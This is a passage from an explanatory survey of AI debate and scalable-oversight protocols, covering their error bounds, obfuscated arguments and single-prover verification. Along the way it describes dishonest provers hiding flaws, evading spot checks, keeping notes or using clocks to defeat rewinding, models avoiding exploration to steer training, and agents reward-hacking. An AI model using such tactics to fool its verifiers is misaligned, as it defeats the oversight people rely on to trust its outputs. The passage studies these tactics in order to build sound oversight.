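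The number of answers needed for a single debate is a much bigger problem. The protocol requires r = 192·d²·log 100 answers to the same question, and the proof uses the natural logarithm. For K = 1, which is a very stable computation, d is 150 and r is about 19.9 million. At one minute per answer, this would take one person about 166 years of full-time work. If B objected in all 231 debates, the judge would need 4.6 billion answers.

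The number of judgements is constant in the sense that it doesn't grow with T. But people could carry out the whole computation themselves, which takes at most T judgements and has an error below 1/3. With these constants and K = 1, the debate saves human effort only if the computation involves more than about 20 million judgements.

r is this large partly because the proof is looser than it needs to be. Hoeffding's inequality is sharper than the bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use, and reduces r to a sixth. Their d is also larger than necessary, since the same argument still gives errors of 2/5 with d = 48K. Both changes together bring r down to about 340,000 for K = 1. r remains large mostly because a probability has to be measured to within a fraction of a percentage point, and halving the tolerance quadruples the number of answers needed.

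The honest debaters have to estimate these probabilities too, and in the proof they do so by sampling their own predictions of what people would say. For a million steps and K = 1, the printed constants require about 80 million predictions per step.

K also grows quickly for tasks in which every detail counts. In the contract with 1,000 passages, a small shift in each probability can have 1,000 times the effect on the verdict, so K is about 1,000. That makes r about 20 trillion, and having someone read the whole contract would take far less work.

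If people mostly agree on such tasks, a better option is to define the correct answer to each question as the majority view, use the simple protocol in which B names one step, and let a panel vote on that step. If 90% of people agree on every passage, a panel of nine gets the majority view wrong less than once in 1,000 votes. Both errors are then below 0.1%, with only nine judgements needed. The protocol that needs more judgements is for computations that depend on the exact probabilities, or on questions that divide people almost evenly.

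### The computer-checked version

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved the theorem for random answers in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The Lean constants differ from the printed ones, and the researchers advise readers to trust the Lean constants when in doubt. The figure of 20 million therefore comes from the printed protocol and is not the smallest number with which a debate can work.

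Both versions have the same error rates, although the wording may suggest otherwise. When a mathematician asked about the Lean result's "completeness 3/5 and soundness 3/5", Irving (2023) replied in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* that both were probabilities of success and only had to exceed 1/2. "Soundness 3/5" means that the judge rejects a false claim with probability at least 3/5, so the soundness error is again 2/5.

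The Lean theorem is slightly stronger in one respect. According to its documentation, Reservoir's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lipschitz condition must hold only for the question under debate, whereas the paper requires it for all questions at once. However, the Lean version measures running time only in oracle queries and leaves out memory. It also takes its random numbers from an outside source, so the computer has not checked the step in which the debaters generate them together, which relies on the copies not communicating.

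### How much of a debate does the judge have to read?

A judge's time also depends on how much of the transcript the judge reads. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to reach the right verdict on every input. This count includes bits of both the input and the debaters' messages. The debaters have unlimited computing power, and the judge uses no randomness, so the soundness and completeness errors are both 0.

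One of their theorems concerns functions that a circuit of s logic gates can compute. A writes down the value of every gate, and B names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes log₂ s bits, and then the values of that gate and its two inputs. The total is log₂ s + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a circuit of a million gates.

The main theorem applies the same trick to the judge. After an ordinary debate, A writes out, gate by gate, how the judge would evaluate it, and B names one gate. A polynomial-time judge corresponds to a circuit of polynomial size, and the logarithm of a polynomial in n is at most a constant times log n. The exact result is an equality:

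PSPACE/poly = the functions with debate query complexity O(log n)

PSPACE/poly is PSPACE in which the computer also gets a hint of polynomial length, which must be the same for all inputs of the same length. The converse holds because a judge that reads only a logarithmic number of bits can follow only polynomially many paths, so a table of polynomial size can list them all and serve as the hint.

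If the function depends on all n bits of its input, the judge must read at least log n bits, because with fewer there would be some input bit that the judge never looks at. For an input of a million bits, the minimum is 20. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of "around 20 queries" for such inputs, however complex the problem. The theorem's upper bound can be higher, because the constant in O(log n) depends on the problem. If the original judge's circuit has n² gates, the upper bound is 43 bits.

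In both cases, nearly all the bits the judge reads give the gate's number. The judge then only has to look up whether, say, an AND gate with inputs 1 and 0 should output 1. These are bits of a formal computation, so the count can't be compared directly with the number of questions put to a lawyer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the effect of adding human judgements to this model as an open problem.

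They also consider a judge who tosses coins and may err with probability up to 1/3. If the function depends on all n input bits, this judge still has to read at least log n − 3 bits, or 17 for a million-bit input. They then show how to replace a randomised judge who reads q bits with a deterministic one who reads fewer than q + log N + 10, where N is the combined length of the input and the debate. They conclude that randomness doesn't help for problems in PSPACE.

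The judge can read much less of the debate if reading the input doesn't count towards the total. Drucker describes a theorem by Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor showing that, for every problem in PSPACE, a randomised judge who knows the whole input needs to read only a constant number of bits of the debate. The completeness error is 0, and the soundness error is a constant below 1, which repetition can reduce. But the proof relies on the PCP theorem, a result about proofs that a verifier can check by reading a few randomly chosen bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the PCP theorem fails when the computation can consult a black box such as human judgement.

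All these results on how many bits the judge must read are for debaters with unlimited computing power. It is an open problem whether a logarithmic number of bits is still enough when the honest debater has to run in polynomial time.

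## What if the honest debater cannot find the flaw?

In the debate about the number of primes below 16, B wins because B knows the true count for each half of the range and can pick the half that A got wrong. A dishonest debater can try to prevent this by choosing an argument whose flaw is too hard to find.

Suppose the question is whether a 617-digit number x is prime, and x is the product of two primes of about 309 digits each. Both debaters can learn that x is not prime by running the Miller–Rabin test, a fast check that uses random numbers, so they know that x has a factor between 2 and √x. But no publicly known method can find that factor in a reasonable time, and the security of the RSA cryptosystem depends on this. A claims that x is prime because no number in the lower half of the range from 2 to √x divides x, and no number in the upper half does either. One of these statements is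 false. B has to dispute one of them without knowing which is false, and A then splits the disputed half in the same way.

B can only guess which range contains a factor. If B guesses wrong once, the debate moves to a range with no factor, where everything A says is true, and A wins. The probability that B guesses right at every step down to the factor is roughly 1 in 10³⁰⁸, so the soundness error is practically 1, even though both debaters know that the claim is false.

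In *Debate update*, a 2020 account of experiments with human debaters, Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument is a false argument whose flaw neither debater can efficiently find.

The theorems about debate still hold. In the theorem by Irving and colleagues, the honest debater has unlimited computing power, which is enough to factor x. In doubly-efficient debate, the designer fixes the steps of the computation in advance. If those steps are the Miller–Rabin test, B can run the test and point to A's first error. B may be unable to find the flaw when A can choose how to break the question down.

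Debaters need that freedom when the full human-readable argument is too long to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a model that reaches its answer in T large steps, each of which a person would need T smaller steps to check. Writing everything out takes T² steps. If A writes out only the T large steps, and then the T small steps behind the one that B disputes, the debate takes about 2T steps. For T = 1,000, that is 2,000 steps instead of a million. But if one large step is wrong and B can't tell which, B has to go through all of them, and the debate again takes a million steps.

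### How easy is it to hide a flaw?

Barnes and Christiano don't expect the factoring argument to fool anyone, because a judge can learn that factors are hard to find and will then see that B's failure to produce one proves nothing. They are more worried about a general recipe for such arguments, which they illustrate with formal logic.

To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement Y that neither side can settle and that has about a 50% chance of being true. The debater then asserts "Y" and "Y implies F". Because F is false, exactly one of these assertions is false, the first if Y is false and the second if Y is true, but nobody knows which. The debater can defend either assertion in the same way, using a new unsettled statement. A false assertion splits into one true and one false, and a true one can be split into two true ones. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 assertions,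 of which exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

In the experiments, people debated physics problems before judges who knew less physics than they did. Barnes and Christiano found that they could construct obfuscated arguments for every problem they studied, including one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string. The honest arguments looked similar. Two of them had about 30 statements each when less than half written out, and a mistake in any one of many statements could have undermined the conclusion. In one, the two sides' probabilities for a final statement were never further apart than 100% and 96%, so a judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater.

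The judge thus sees much the same thing in both cases. One debater presents a long argument, and the other says there must be a mistake somewhere but can't say where. Checking a few statements at random doesn't help much, since nearly all of those in the dishonest argument are true as well.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, one can essentially trust only what the debaters could verify themselves. In complexity terms, debate drops from PSPACE to MA, the class of problems where a prover writes down one proof of feasible length and a verifier checks it using random coins, so a second debater adds little.

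### Which error goes up?

If the judge accepts every claim in which the opponent fails to find a flaw, obfuscated arguments raise the soundness error. The judge can prevent this by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but that would also reject the honest arguments about physics and so raise the completeness error.

Barnes discussed this with the researcher Jacob Pfau in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a forum post about a protocol designed to deal with obfuscation. Barnes praised the mathematics but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Pfau asked why, and suggested that Barnes might already have known that they should be a problem only for completeness. Barnes replied that this had always been the idea. The 2020 post was about how to tell a certain class of honest arguments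 from obfuscated ones, and it didn't rule out getting soundness by having the judge ignore anything suspicious. Barnes thinks the new protocol doesn't solve the examples in that post.

So a protocol's usefulness depends largely on which honest arguments it accepts. It can have a low soundness error despite obfuscated arguments and still be of little use if it rejects most of the true claims that people need to check.

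One proposal in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* tries to distinguish the two kinds of argument by letting B challenge A to solve a related problem to which B has secretly planted the solution. In the factoring debate, B could multiply two large primes and ask A which range contains a factor of the product. If A can't answer, A's assurances about the ranges for x are not evidence. This works in some examples but fails in others, because B can't always plant a solution.

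### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes a protocol in which the honest opponent does not have to find the flaw. One model, Alice the prover, makes an argument. The other, Bob the estimator, only has to say how likely each part of it is to be true.

Alice begins by answering the question, and Bob states a probability that the correct answer is "yes". The protocol draws "yes" or "no" with that probability, and Alice earns a small reward if the draw matches Alice's answer. The question then becomes the first claim under debate, and each round goes like this:

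1. Alice bets that Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. Alice breaks the claim into q subclaims. An agreed rule, such as a majority vote, determines the truth of the claim from the truth of the subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim in turn. It may depend on how the earlier subclaims turn out.
4. The protocol draws "true" or "false" for each subclaim according to Bob's probabilities and applies the rule, which gives 1 for true or 0 for false. If Alice bet "too low", Alice receives the stake for the round times the difference between this result and Bob's earlier probability. For "too high" the sign is reversed, and for "about right" the payoff is zero. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.
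5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim.

After the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and this verdict replaces the random draw.

Suppose Bob gave a claim a probability of 0.3, and Alice bets that this is too low. Alice splits the claim into three subclaims, and the claim is judged true if at least two of them are. If Bob gives each subclaim an independent probability of 0.9, at least two are true with probability 0.97, and Alice wins two thirds of the stake on average. Bob can avoid this loss by giving each subclaim 0.37, which lowers the probability that at least two are true to about 0.31. But if the subclaims are true, Bob has now understated all three, and Alice can bet on one of them in the next round.

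In the factoring argument with ten ranges, Bob doesn't know which range contains the factor, so Bob gives each a 10% chance and adds that exactly one of them does. This agrees with Bob's earlier estimate that x isn't prime. Alice can pick a range and bet that 10% is too high. Alice gains 0.1 of the stake nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 of it the other time, so the average gain is zero. Alice also gets no initial reward, because Bob gave "prime" a probability of zero. Alice could profit only by knowing more than Bob about where the factor is.

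### Why honest arguments must be stable

Bob can use the same estimates dishonestly. Suppose all 1,000 passages of a contract are acceptable, but Bob says that exactly one is bad and gives each a 1 in 1,000 chance of being bad. These estimates are consistent with his false claim that the contract is flawed, and each is off by only 0.001, so an honest Alice who bets on any passage gains only 0.001 of the stake.

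The guarantee for an honest Alice therefore requires a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. The contract has ρ = 1,000. A majority vote over many papers has ρ = 4 if two thirds of them support the conclusion.

Errors can shrink from one round to the next, so the stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round to compensate. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, the initial reward is 1/256, the rounds have stakes of 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, and the final human verdict has a stake of 1.

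Suppose the answer is "yes", Alice says so, and Bob gives it a probability of zero. Alice gets no initial reward. To stay consistent, Bob must be wrong by at least 1/4 about some subclaim, then by at least 1/16 about some part of it, and by at least 1/64 about the claim that the person judges. Alice always picks the subclaim where Bob is furthest from the truth, so Alice gains at least 1/64 from the final verdict. If Bob gives more accurate estimates partway through, Bob loses at least as much for being inconsistent. By lying, Bob avoids losing 1/256 but loses at least 1/64, so Bob's best response to an honest Alice is to be honest.

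The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the first preprint's main theorem. The error came from the definition of stability. The first definition limited the error in Bob's estimate of each subclaim given every possible pattern of earlier answers, and the theorem set ρ = 1/2 so that errors would shrink as they passed up to the conclusion. The corrected definition uses the overall probability of each subclaim and allows Bob to correlate the errors.

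Suppose a majority vote combines three subclaims, all of them true. If Bob declares each one false independently with probability 10%, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But he can instead coordinate the errors, declaring each of the three possible pairs false with probability 5% and leaving all three subclaims alone the other 85% of the time. Each subclaim is still declared false with probability 10%, but the majority is now wrong 15% of the time. The value of ρ for a majority vote over three true subclaims is therefore 1.5, and no rule that depends on the subclaims at all can have ρ below 1.

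### What Theorem 6.1 guarantees

The main result, Theorem 6.1, concerns a set 𝒜 of strategies for Alice, such as all models of a certain size, and questions of length n drawn from some distribution. In the corrected version, it has two parts:

- **Completeness:** Suppose that some strategy in 𝒜 can answer the question and every subclaim correctly on a fraction 1 − γ of questions, and that its arguments are ρ-stable on a fraction 1 − γ. Then an honest Alice has an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on a fraction 1 − 2γ of questions, whatever Bob does.
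- **Soundness:** For every Alice in 𝒜 and every η > 0, there is a Bob such that Alice's expected payoff, averaged over the questions, is at most Pr[Alice's answer is correct]/ρ^(d+1) + η. Bob's size is O(q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²), counted in steps that may each consult Alice's strategy.

Only the completeness part requires stability. On average, Alice gains nothing from an unstable or obfuscated argument for a false claim, or from an unstable argument for a true one. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety.

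The requirement that Alice can answer every subclaim also matters. Irving explains in the comments that without this requirement, one could rewrite any problem with the polynomials that Shamir's theorem uses. Every claim would then have plenty of supporting evidence, and the argument would look stable on paper.

Completeness and soundness here are bounds on payoffs, whereas a soundness error is a probability of acceptance. To get error rates, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a second theorem about Stackelberg equilibria, in which one player commits to a strategy first and the other gives the best response to it. If Alice commits first and the conditions for completeness hold on nearly all questions, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly in every equilibrium. For this result, they set η = ε/ρ^(d+1).

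For 95% accuracy, ε is 0.01. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, an honest Alice earns at least 1/256, or about 0.004. An Alice who is right on only 95% of questions earns at most 0.95/256 + η, where η is about 0.00004. Training therefore has to detect a difference of less than 0.0002 in a game whose last round alone can give a payoff of up to 1. The theorem also covers only equilibria in which each player's payoff is within 0.00004 of the best achievable.

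The bound on Bob's size then contains the factor 1/η², which is about 655 million. It also contains the factor q·2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is about 11 billion for ten subclaims and has more than 90 digits for 99, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat q as a small constant. These are upper bounds from a proof, and much smaller estimators may do as well in practice. But "comparable to Alice" in the paper means that Bob's size grows only polynomially as questions get longer, which allows very large constants.

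Soundness holds only on average over questions, so repeating the debate may not reveal which 5% Alice gets wrong. A developer can still use the payoffs to check Alice's overall accuracy. If Alice earns an average of 0.98/256 against the Bob described in the theorem, Alice must be right at least 97% of the time. If Bob is poorly trained, the developer can't infer anything about Alice's accuracy from the same payoff.

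### Can training find Bob?

Bob's strategy may depend on Alice's, so the proof fixes Alice's strategy first and then constructs Bob's by gradient descent. It starts with an estimator that assigns equal probability to every pattern of true and false subclaims. Whenever Alice can tell the estimates from the truth, a small correction reduces the difference she detects. After a limited number of corrections, she can no longer tell the estimates from the truth.

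No one can run this procedure, because each correction requires knowing which subclaims are true. The proof uses it only to show that a small enough Bob exists. In the exchange with Barnes, Pfau suggested that this result might be too weak to matter in practice.

Bob also has to know what Alice knows. One commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the setting assumes two similar models, with Bob able to see either Alice's thoughts or her context. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to steer the argument in ways Bob can't counter. In the theorem, the corresponding assumption is that Bob has access to Alice's strategy at every step.

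Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several training updates to Bob for each update to Alice, so that Alice always learns against a near-best response. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried this with two copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, on reading-comprehension questions about long passages. They ran up to 100 iterations, updating the estimator in every iteration and the prover in every fifth. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information, and they didn't become more truthful.

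Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between equilibrium incentives and what gradient-based training can learn. Their experiment is weak evidence for such a general explanation. The models were tiny, and the untrained estimator sometimes failed to output a valid probability. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator on a stronger model's correct verdicts for every subclaim, instead of on the game's payoffs.

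### A protocol for every single question

In 2026 Li and colleagues published a protocol for the same class of stable arguments, without the average over questions and without a Bob who depends on Alice. It is also simpler. As before, Alice answers the question first, and everyone agrees on the rule for combining subclaims. Each round then has three steps:

1. Alice breaks the current claim into subclaims and says of each whether it is true. Alice loses at once if these answers don't imply the claim.
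2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in the answers. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and the debate continues with it.

At the bottom, a person judges one claim. Alice wins if Alice's answer to it was right.

The measure in step 2 is the fractional block sensitivity. Bob gives each of Alice's answers a weight of zero or more, so that every set of answers whose reversal would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. Bob finds weights that reach this minimum by linear programming, a standard optimisation method, and picks each subclaim with a probability proportional to its weight.

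If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all of her wrong answers must overturn it. The weights of the wrong answers therefore sum to at least 1, while the weights of all the answers sum to at most ρ, so Bob picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ without needing to know which answers are wrong. In an appendix, Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that fractional block sensitivity equals the ρ in their corrected definition of stability.

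Li and colleagues illustrate the measure with a research agent that defends a statistical assumption by citing the literature. The assumption counts as justified if a majority of the published papers are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers are correct and support the assumption. If at most half do, she has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. That is at least a quarter of the papers she counted in favour, so picking one of those at random exposes her false answer with probability at least 1/4, which gives ρ = 4.

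If Alice says that 50 of 99 papers are in favour, a single false answer is enough to reverse the result. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it, and ρ is 50. With a limit of 4, Bob can object to the argument without having read any of the papers.

If Alice's claim is false, each round leads to another false claim with probability at least 1/ρ, so after d rounds she loses with probability at least ρ^(−d). With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is 1/64, so the soundness error of a single debate can be as high as 63/64. The completeness error is 0 if Alice can find a suitable argument and answer all its subclaims. In that case an honest Alice never loses, so the judge can repeat the debate and reject the claim after a single loss. It takes 293 debates to bring the soundness error below 1%, and 878 to bring it below one in a million. Each debate requires at most one human judgement.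 In general, about ρ^d·log n debates make the error negligible for questions of length n.

The table shows how quickly the required resources increase as the vote gets closer. It assumes three rounds with 99 subclaims each and the same vote split every time, which gives 970,299 claims at the bottom level. The limit on ρ is just high enough to allow the argument.

| Subclaims in favour | Wrong answers needed to reverse the vote | ρ | Debates for a soundness error below 1% |
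|---|---|---|---|
| 99 of 99 | 50 | 1.98 | 34 |
| 66 of 99 | 17 | 3.88 | 268 |
| 55 of 99 | 6 | 9.17 | about 3,500 |
| 50 of 99 | 1 | 50 | about 576,000 |

These bounds hold for every question. Honesty is also a dominant strategy for both players. An honest Alice wins against any Bob, and one fixed strategy for Bob works against every dishonest Alice if the judge repeats the debate enough times. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable than in prover-estimator debate, where Bob has to adapt to each new Alice, but they haven't tested this in an experiment.

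### What happens to arguments that depend on every step

The protocol stops the factoring argument, but only because it restricts all arguments in which every subclaim must hold. For those arguments, ρ is the number of subclaims. If ρ is limited to 4 and the debate has three rounds, the argument can contain at most 64 claims at the bottom. If one of those 64 is false, Bob will find it with probability 1/64 by choosing at random. The contract has 1,000 passages, which exceeds this limit. Splitting it into halves over ten rounds lowers ρ to 2, but Bob would then find a single false passage with probability of only about 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1,024. The judge would need thousands of debates, which would take more work than reading the contract.

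Barnes and Christiano anticipated this limit in 2020, writing that one might be able to trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws, either because the argument is small or because it stays correct unless it has many flaws. Bob's strategy in the new protocol is such a random search, with the best possible weights.

It also explains why Barnes doesn't consider the original examples solved. In one of them, the honest debater argues that a number is composite because a primality test says so, and gives a mathematical proof that the test works. One false lemma would invalidate the proof, so it is about as unstable as the dishonest argument. The two arguments differ because the debaters understand the mathematics well enough to spot a false lemma, but neither protocol gives the honest debater credit for that. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for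 mathematical subclaims and prover-estimator debate for those that rest on noisy evidence. That would not help with assessing a contract, which depends on every passage and on human judgement at the same time.

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better as long as human judgement is a black box. Their lower bound assumes that Bob is honest, works with the judge and sees the whole tree of subclaims. If each step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and the claims at the bottom are all about different questions, then Bob and the judge need at least (1 − 2ε)·ρ^d queries to be right with probability 1 − ε. For ρ = 4, three rounds and 99% reliability, the minimum is 63 queries, compared with the 293 debates above. The proof resembles the argument about the one bad passage. Among all the sets of answers that could overturn the conclusion, there is always one in which Bob and the judge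 are unlikely to check any answer.

The count includes Bob's own predictions of what a person would say, so doubly-efficient debate doesn't contradict the bound. A person answers only one question in that protocol, but its honest debaters have to work through the whole tree, which has q^d claims at the bottom.

Li and colleagues mention that exploiting Alice's computational limits might offer a way past the bound, since Bob can solve the same problems. They consider it implausible that anyone could open up human judgement the way Shamir's proof opens up a computation.

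## Can one untrusted model be checked without an opponent?

Every debate protocol relies on a second model playing its part properly to protect against false claims. Chen and colleagues doubt that developers can count on this. They describe debate as needing two equally able models with an incentive to argue against each other, one of which must be truthful. Guan and colleagues add that oversight matters most when developers don't know whether they can trust any model.

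### The zero-sum reply

The usual reply is that the second model only has to try to win. Debate is zero-sum, so training rewards a model for exposing its opponent's lies, and an agreement not to expose each other can't benefit both models. Irving and colleagues point out that this remains true even if the models remember earlier debates and could cooperate across them.

The payoffs have to be exactly opposed for this to work. If a developer also penalises both models whenever a debate leaves the judge confused, a model may do better to ignore a flaw that is hard to explain. Training can also only reinforce what the models try. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, include guaranteed exploration among the assumptions debate needs, because a model might avoid a highly rewarded strategy to keep training from reinforcing it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal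 Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that 94% of coding agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work, although these agents were teammates and not opponents in a zero-sum game.

Zero-sum training doesn't make the debaters equally able either. Two copies of one model are evenly matched, but they tend to overlook the same flaws. The forum post *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* acknowledges that a judge can't tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one if a dishonest player can always find another convincing reply.

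A protocol with a single prover avoids these worries because it needs an honest model only for completeness. No such protocol can work for every computation that consults an oracle, so Chen and colleagues look for computations where one can work.

### Spot checks on a robust computation

The main condition is that the computation is ε-robust, meaning its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change.

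Suppose a computation outputs "yes" if a panel would judge that more than 500 of 1,000 studies are sound and support some claim, but the panel would approve only 300. To make the output "yes", a model has to misreport at least 201 studies. If it writes down all 1,000 answers and the verifier puts randomly chosen ones to the panel, each check has more than a 1/5 chance of exposing a false answer. The chance that every check misses is less than 1% after 21 checks and less than one in a million after 62. In general, if at least a fraction ε of the answers are false, k checks all miss with probability at most (1 − ε)^k, so the verifier needs a number of checks proportional to 1/ε, however many studies there are. In the contract with one bad passage among 1,000, 21 checks would find the flaw only 2% of the time.

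Chen and colleagues require this margin for every input. A simple majority vote fails that test, because some question will split the studies 501 to 499. Guan and colleagues require it only for the input at hand, but then the verifier needs some reason to believe that this vote isn't close. One remedy is to accept only if the model's record shows more than 700 studies in favour. If the true answer is "no", at least 201 entries must then be false, whatever the question. This raises the completeness error, because the verifier now rejects true claims that rest on a narrow majority. The debate protocol of Li and colleagues involves a similar tradeoff when Bob objects to an argument that is too sensitive.

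An honest prover never fails in these protocols, but only because it knows what the panel would say about every study. A real model has to predict the panel's answers. If it is right 99% of the time, 21 checks will turn up at least one mismatch 19% of the time, causing the verifier to reject a true claim. If the verifier instead makes 40 checks and allows up to two mismatches, the soundness and completeness errors are both below 1% for ε = 0.2.

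### Binding the model to its answers

Spot checks are worthless if the model can wait to see which answers the verifier will check. It could claim that the output is "yes" and then answer all 21 questions truthfully. Every check would pass, because nothing would connect those answers to the conclusion.

With 1,000 studies, the model can send its list first, and the verifier can count the votes. But a computation might involve a billion questions with a lot of processing in between, so the verifier can't read the list or redo the work. The model then has to commit to a list the verifier hasn't read and prove that this list leads to the claimed output. Chen and colleagues give four theorems that do this in different ways.

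The first is for computations in which no question depends on an earlier answer, so the input determines the correct list. The two parties run an interactive proof of proximity, in which the verifier reads only a few entries of a long list and rejects if the list is far from every list that would give the claimed output. The verifier asks the judge the questions in those entries. It also uses the delegation protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues to check that the computation would have asked them.

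But later questions often depend on earlier answers. For example, a reviewer may look up the follow-up to a study only after judging the study sound. A model could then adjust its account of the early answers to fit the later entries the verifier picked. To prevent this, the model in the second protocol starts by sending a checksum for each level of questions. The checksum is a string computed from that level's list of answers, and two different lists have different checksums if both are close to the same third list. This stops the model from switching between near-identical lists. The verifier then works backwards from the last level to the first.

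In the third protocol, which uses cryptography, the model condenses its list into a short fingerprint with a hash tree, which later lets it prove what any single entry says. To change an entry afterwards, the model would have to find two inputs with the same hash, which is infeasible for an efficient prover if the hash function is secure. The model proves that the list behind the fingerprint leads to the claimed output, and the verifier checks 2/ε random entries, or ten for ε = 0.2.

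The fourth protocol handles low-degree oracles, such as a suitably encoded database, and does not require robustness. The model fits one polynomial, G, through the computation's questions and another, F, through the answers, and commits to both. The verifier then picks a random point u and compares F(u) with the oracle's value at G(u). If even one answer is wrong, F differs from the correct polynomial, and the two almost certainly disagree at u. For a million questions, an oracle of degree 100 and 2¹²⁸ possible values of u, a false F passes with probability below 10⁻³⁰.

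In the table, n is the length of the input, ℓ the number of questions in the computation, D the length of its longest chain of steps, and d the number of levels of questions. The table omits constant and logarithmic factors and the length of the questions.

| Protocol | Sound against | Soundness error | Judge's answers | Verifier's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, independent questions | Any prover | 2^−σ | σ/ε | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) |
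| Robust, dependent questions | Any prover | 2^−σ | σd/ε | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) |
| Robust, hash tree | Efficient provers | 1/2 | 1/ε | 1/ε + n |
| Low-degree oracle | Efficient provers | Negligible | 1 | n |

The first two protocols reduce the number of human judgements needed but may not reduce computing by much. For a million questions with ε = 0.2 and D = 100, the term εℓD is 20 million steps. The verifier could run the protocol as if ε were only 0.0001, since a computation that tolerates many changes also tolerates few. This would reduce the term to 10,000 steps, but the judge would have to answer around 10,000 questions instead of a handful, which is worse overall if the judge is a person.

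### Rewinding the model

Guan and colleagues bind the model without cryptography and without the εℓD term. They use the fact that an AI model, unlike a distant server, can run on a machine that the verifier controls. The verifier can therefore save the model's state and restore it later. They call the result a rewindable interactive proof. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The model runs the computation and records every intermediate result, including the oracle's answers. It encodes this transcript with an error-correcting code and keeps it in memory.
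2. The verifier saves the model's state.
3. To read one position of the encoded transcript, the verifier restores the saved state and asks for that position alone. It does this again for each further position.
4. The verifier uses these replies to check that the transcript describes a valid run with the claimed output. It also recovers a random sample of the oracle's answers and compares them with the judge's.

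Since the model always starts from the same state, its reply can depend only on the position in the current request. Its replies to all possible requests are therefore fixed, as if it had handed over a written table of them. The transcript has to be encoded because one with a single wrong step would otherwise look correct almost everywhere. The encodings of any two different transcripts differ in a sizeable fraction of their positions.

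Cross-examination in debate uses separate copies of a model for a similar purpose, but rewinding gives a much better bound here. In the standard two-copy construction, one copy answers all the verifier's requests, and the other answers one of them, chosen at random, as a check. This divides the guaranteed probability of catching a false claim by the number of requests. With 1,000 requests, this would raise a soundness error of 1/3 to 0.9993.

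The basic rewindable protocol has completeness error 0 and soundness error at most 1/3. The soundness bound is the sum of the probabilities of three failures: an invalid transcript passes the check (at most 1/12), the verifier recovers a wrong entry (at most 1/12), or the sample misses all the false oracle answers (at most 1/6). For ε = 0.2, the judge has to answer nine questions. If the verifier restores the model to its initial state before each run, the error bounds multiply, and 26 runs bring the soundness error below 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. After a one-time pass over the description of the computation, the verifier's time depends only on 1/ε and the lengths of the input and output, up to logarithmic factors.

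This bound holds even for provers with unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues consider that an advantage now that AI is casting doubt on cryptographic assumptions. They cite AI-discovered results from October 2026 that, if correct, refute the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about the difficulty of certain search problems, and lead to a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography. The hash-tree protocol doesn't use elliptic curves, but it also relies on an unproved assumption.

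The soundness bound for rewinding no longer applies if the model can keep notes that survive a reset, for example in a file or on a website. Even access to a clock could give it a hint that it has been reset. An agent that needs the internet for its work would therefore have to lose that access before questioning begins. The theory also ignores the work of saving and restoring the model, but each restoration of a large model means copying its whole state.

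### A test with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The oracle was a small classifier that predicts the digit from only six pixels of an image. It classifies 59.4% of random six-pixel views correctly. The computation runs the classifier on many views of the same image and outputs whether more than half of its answers match a proposed digit.

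The researchers used up to 50 images and between 2⁸ and 2²⁶ views per image. The median ε was always between 0.30 and 0.32, so the number of checks hardly changed. The verifier made a median of about 76 queries to the classifier, and 80 for the largest computations, which involved 67 million views. This agrees with the formula, since 0.69⁷⁷ is just below 2⁻⁴¹. A single run had a soundness error of at most 2⁻⁴⁰ because they chose stricter settings than in the basic protocol.

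For the largest computations, the verifier took about an eighth as long as doing the computation directly, while the prover took about 60 times as long. The direct computation was unusually fast, however, because the classifier's answers were already in a table. The verifier would save far more time if each answer required a person or a large model.

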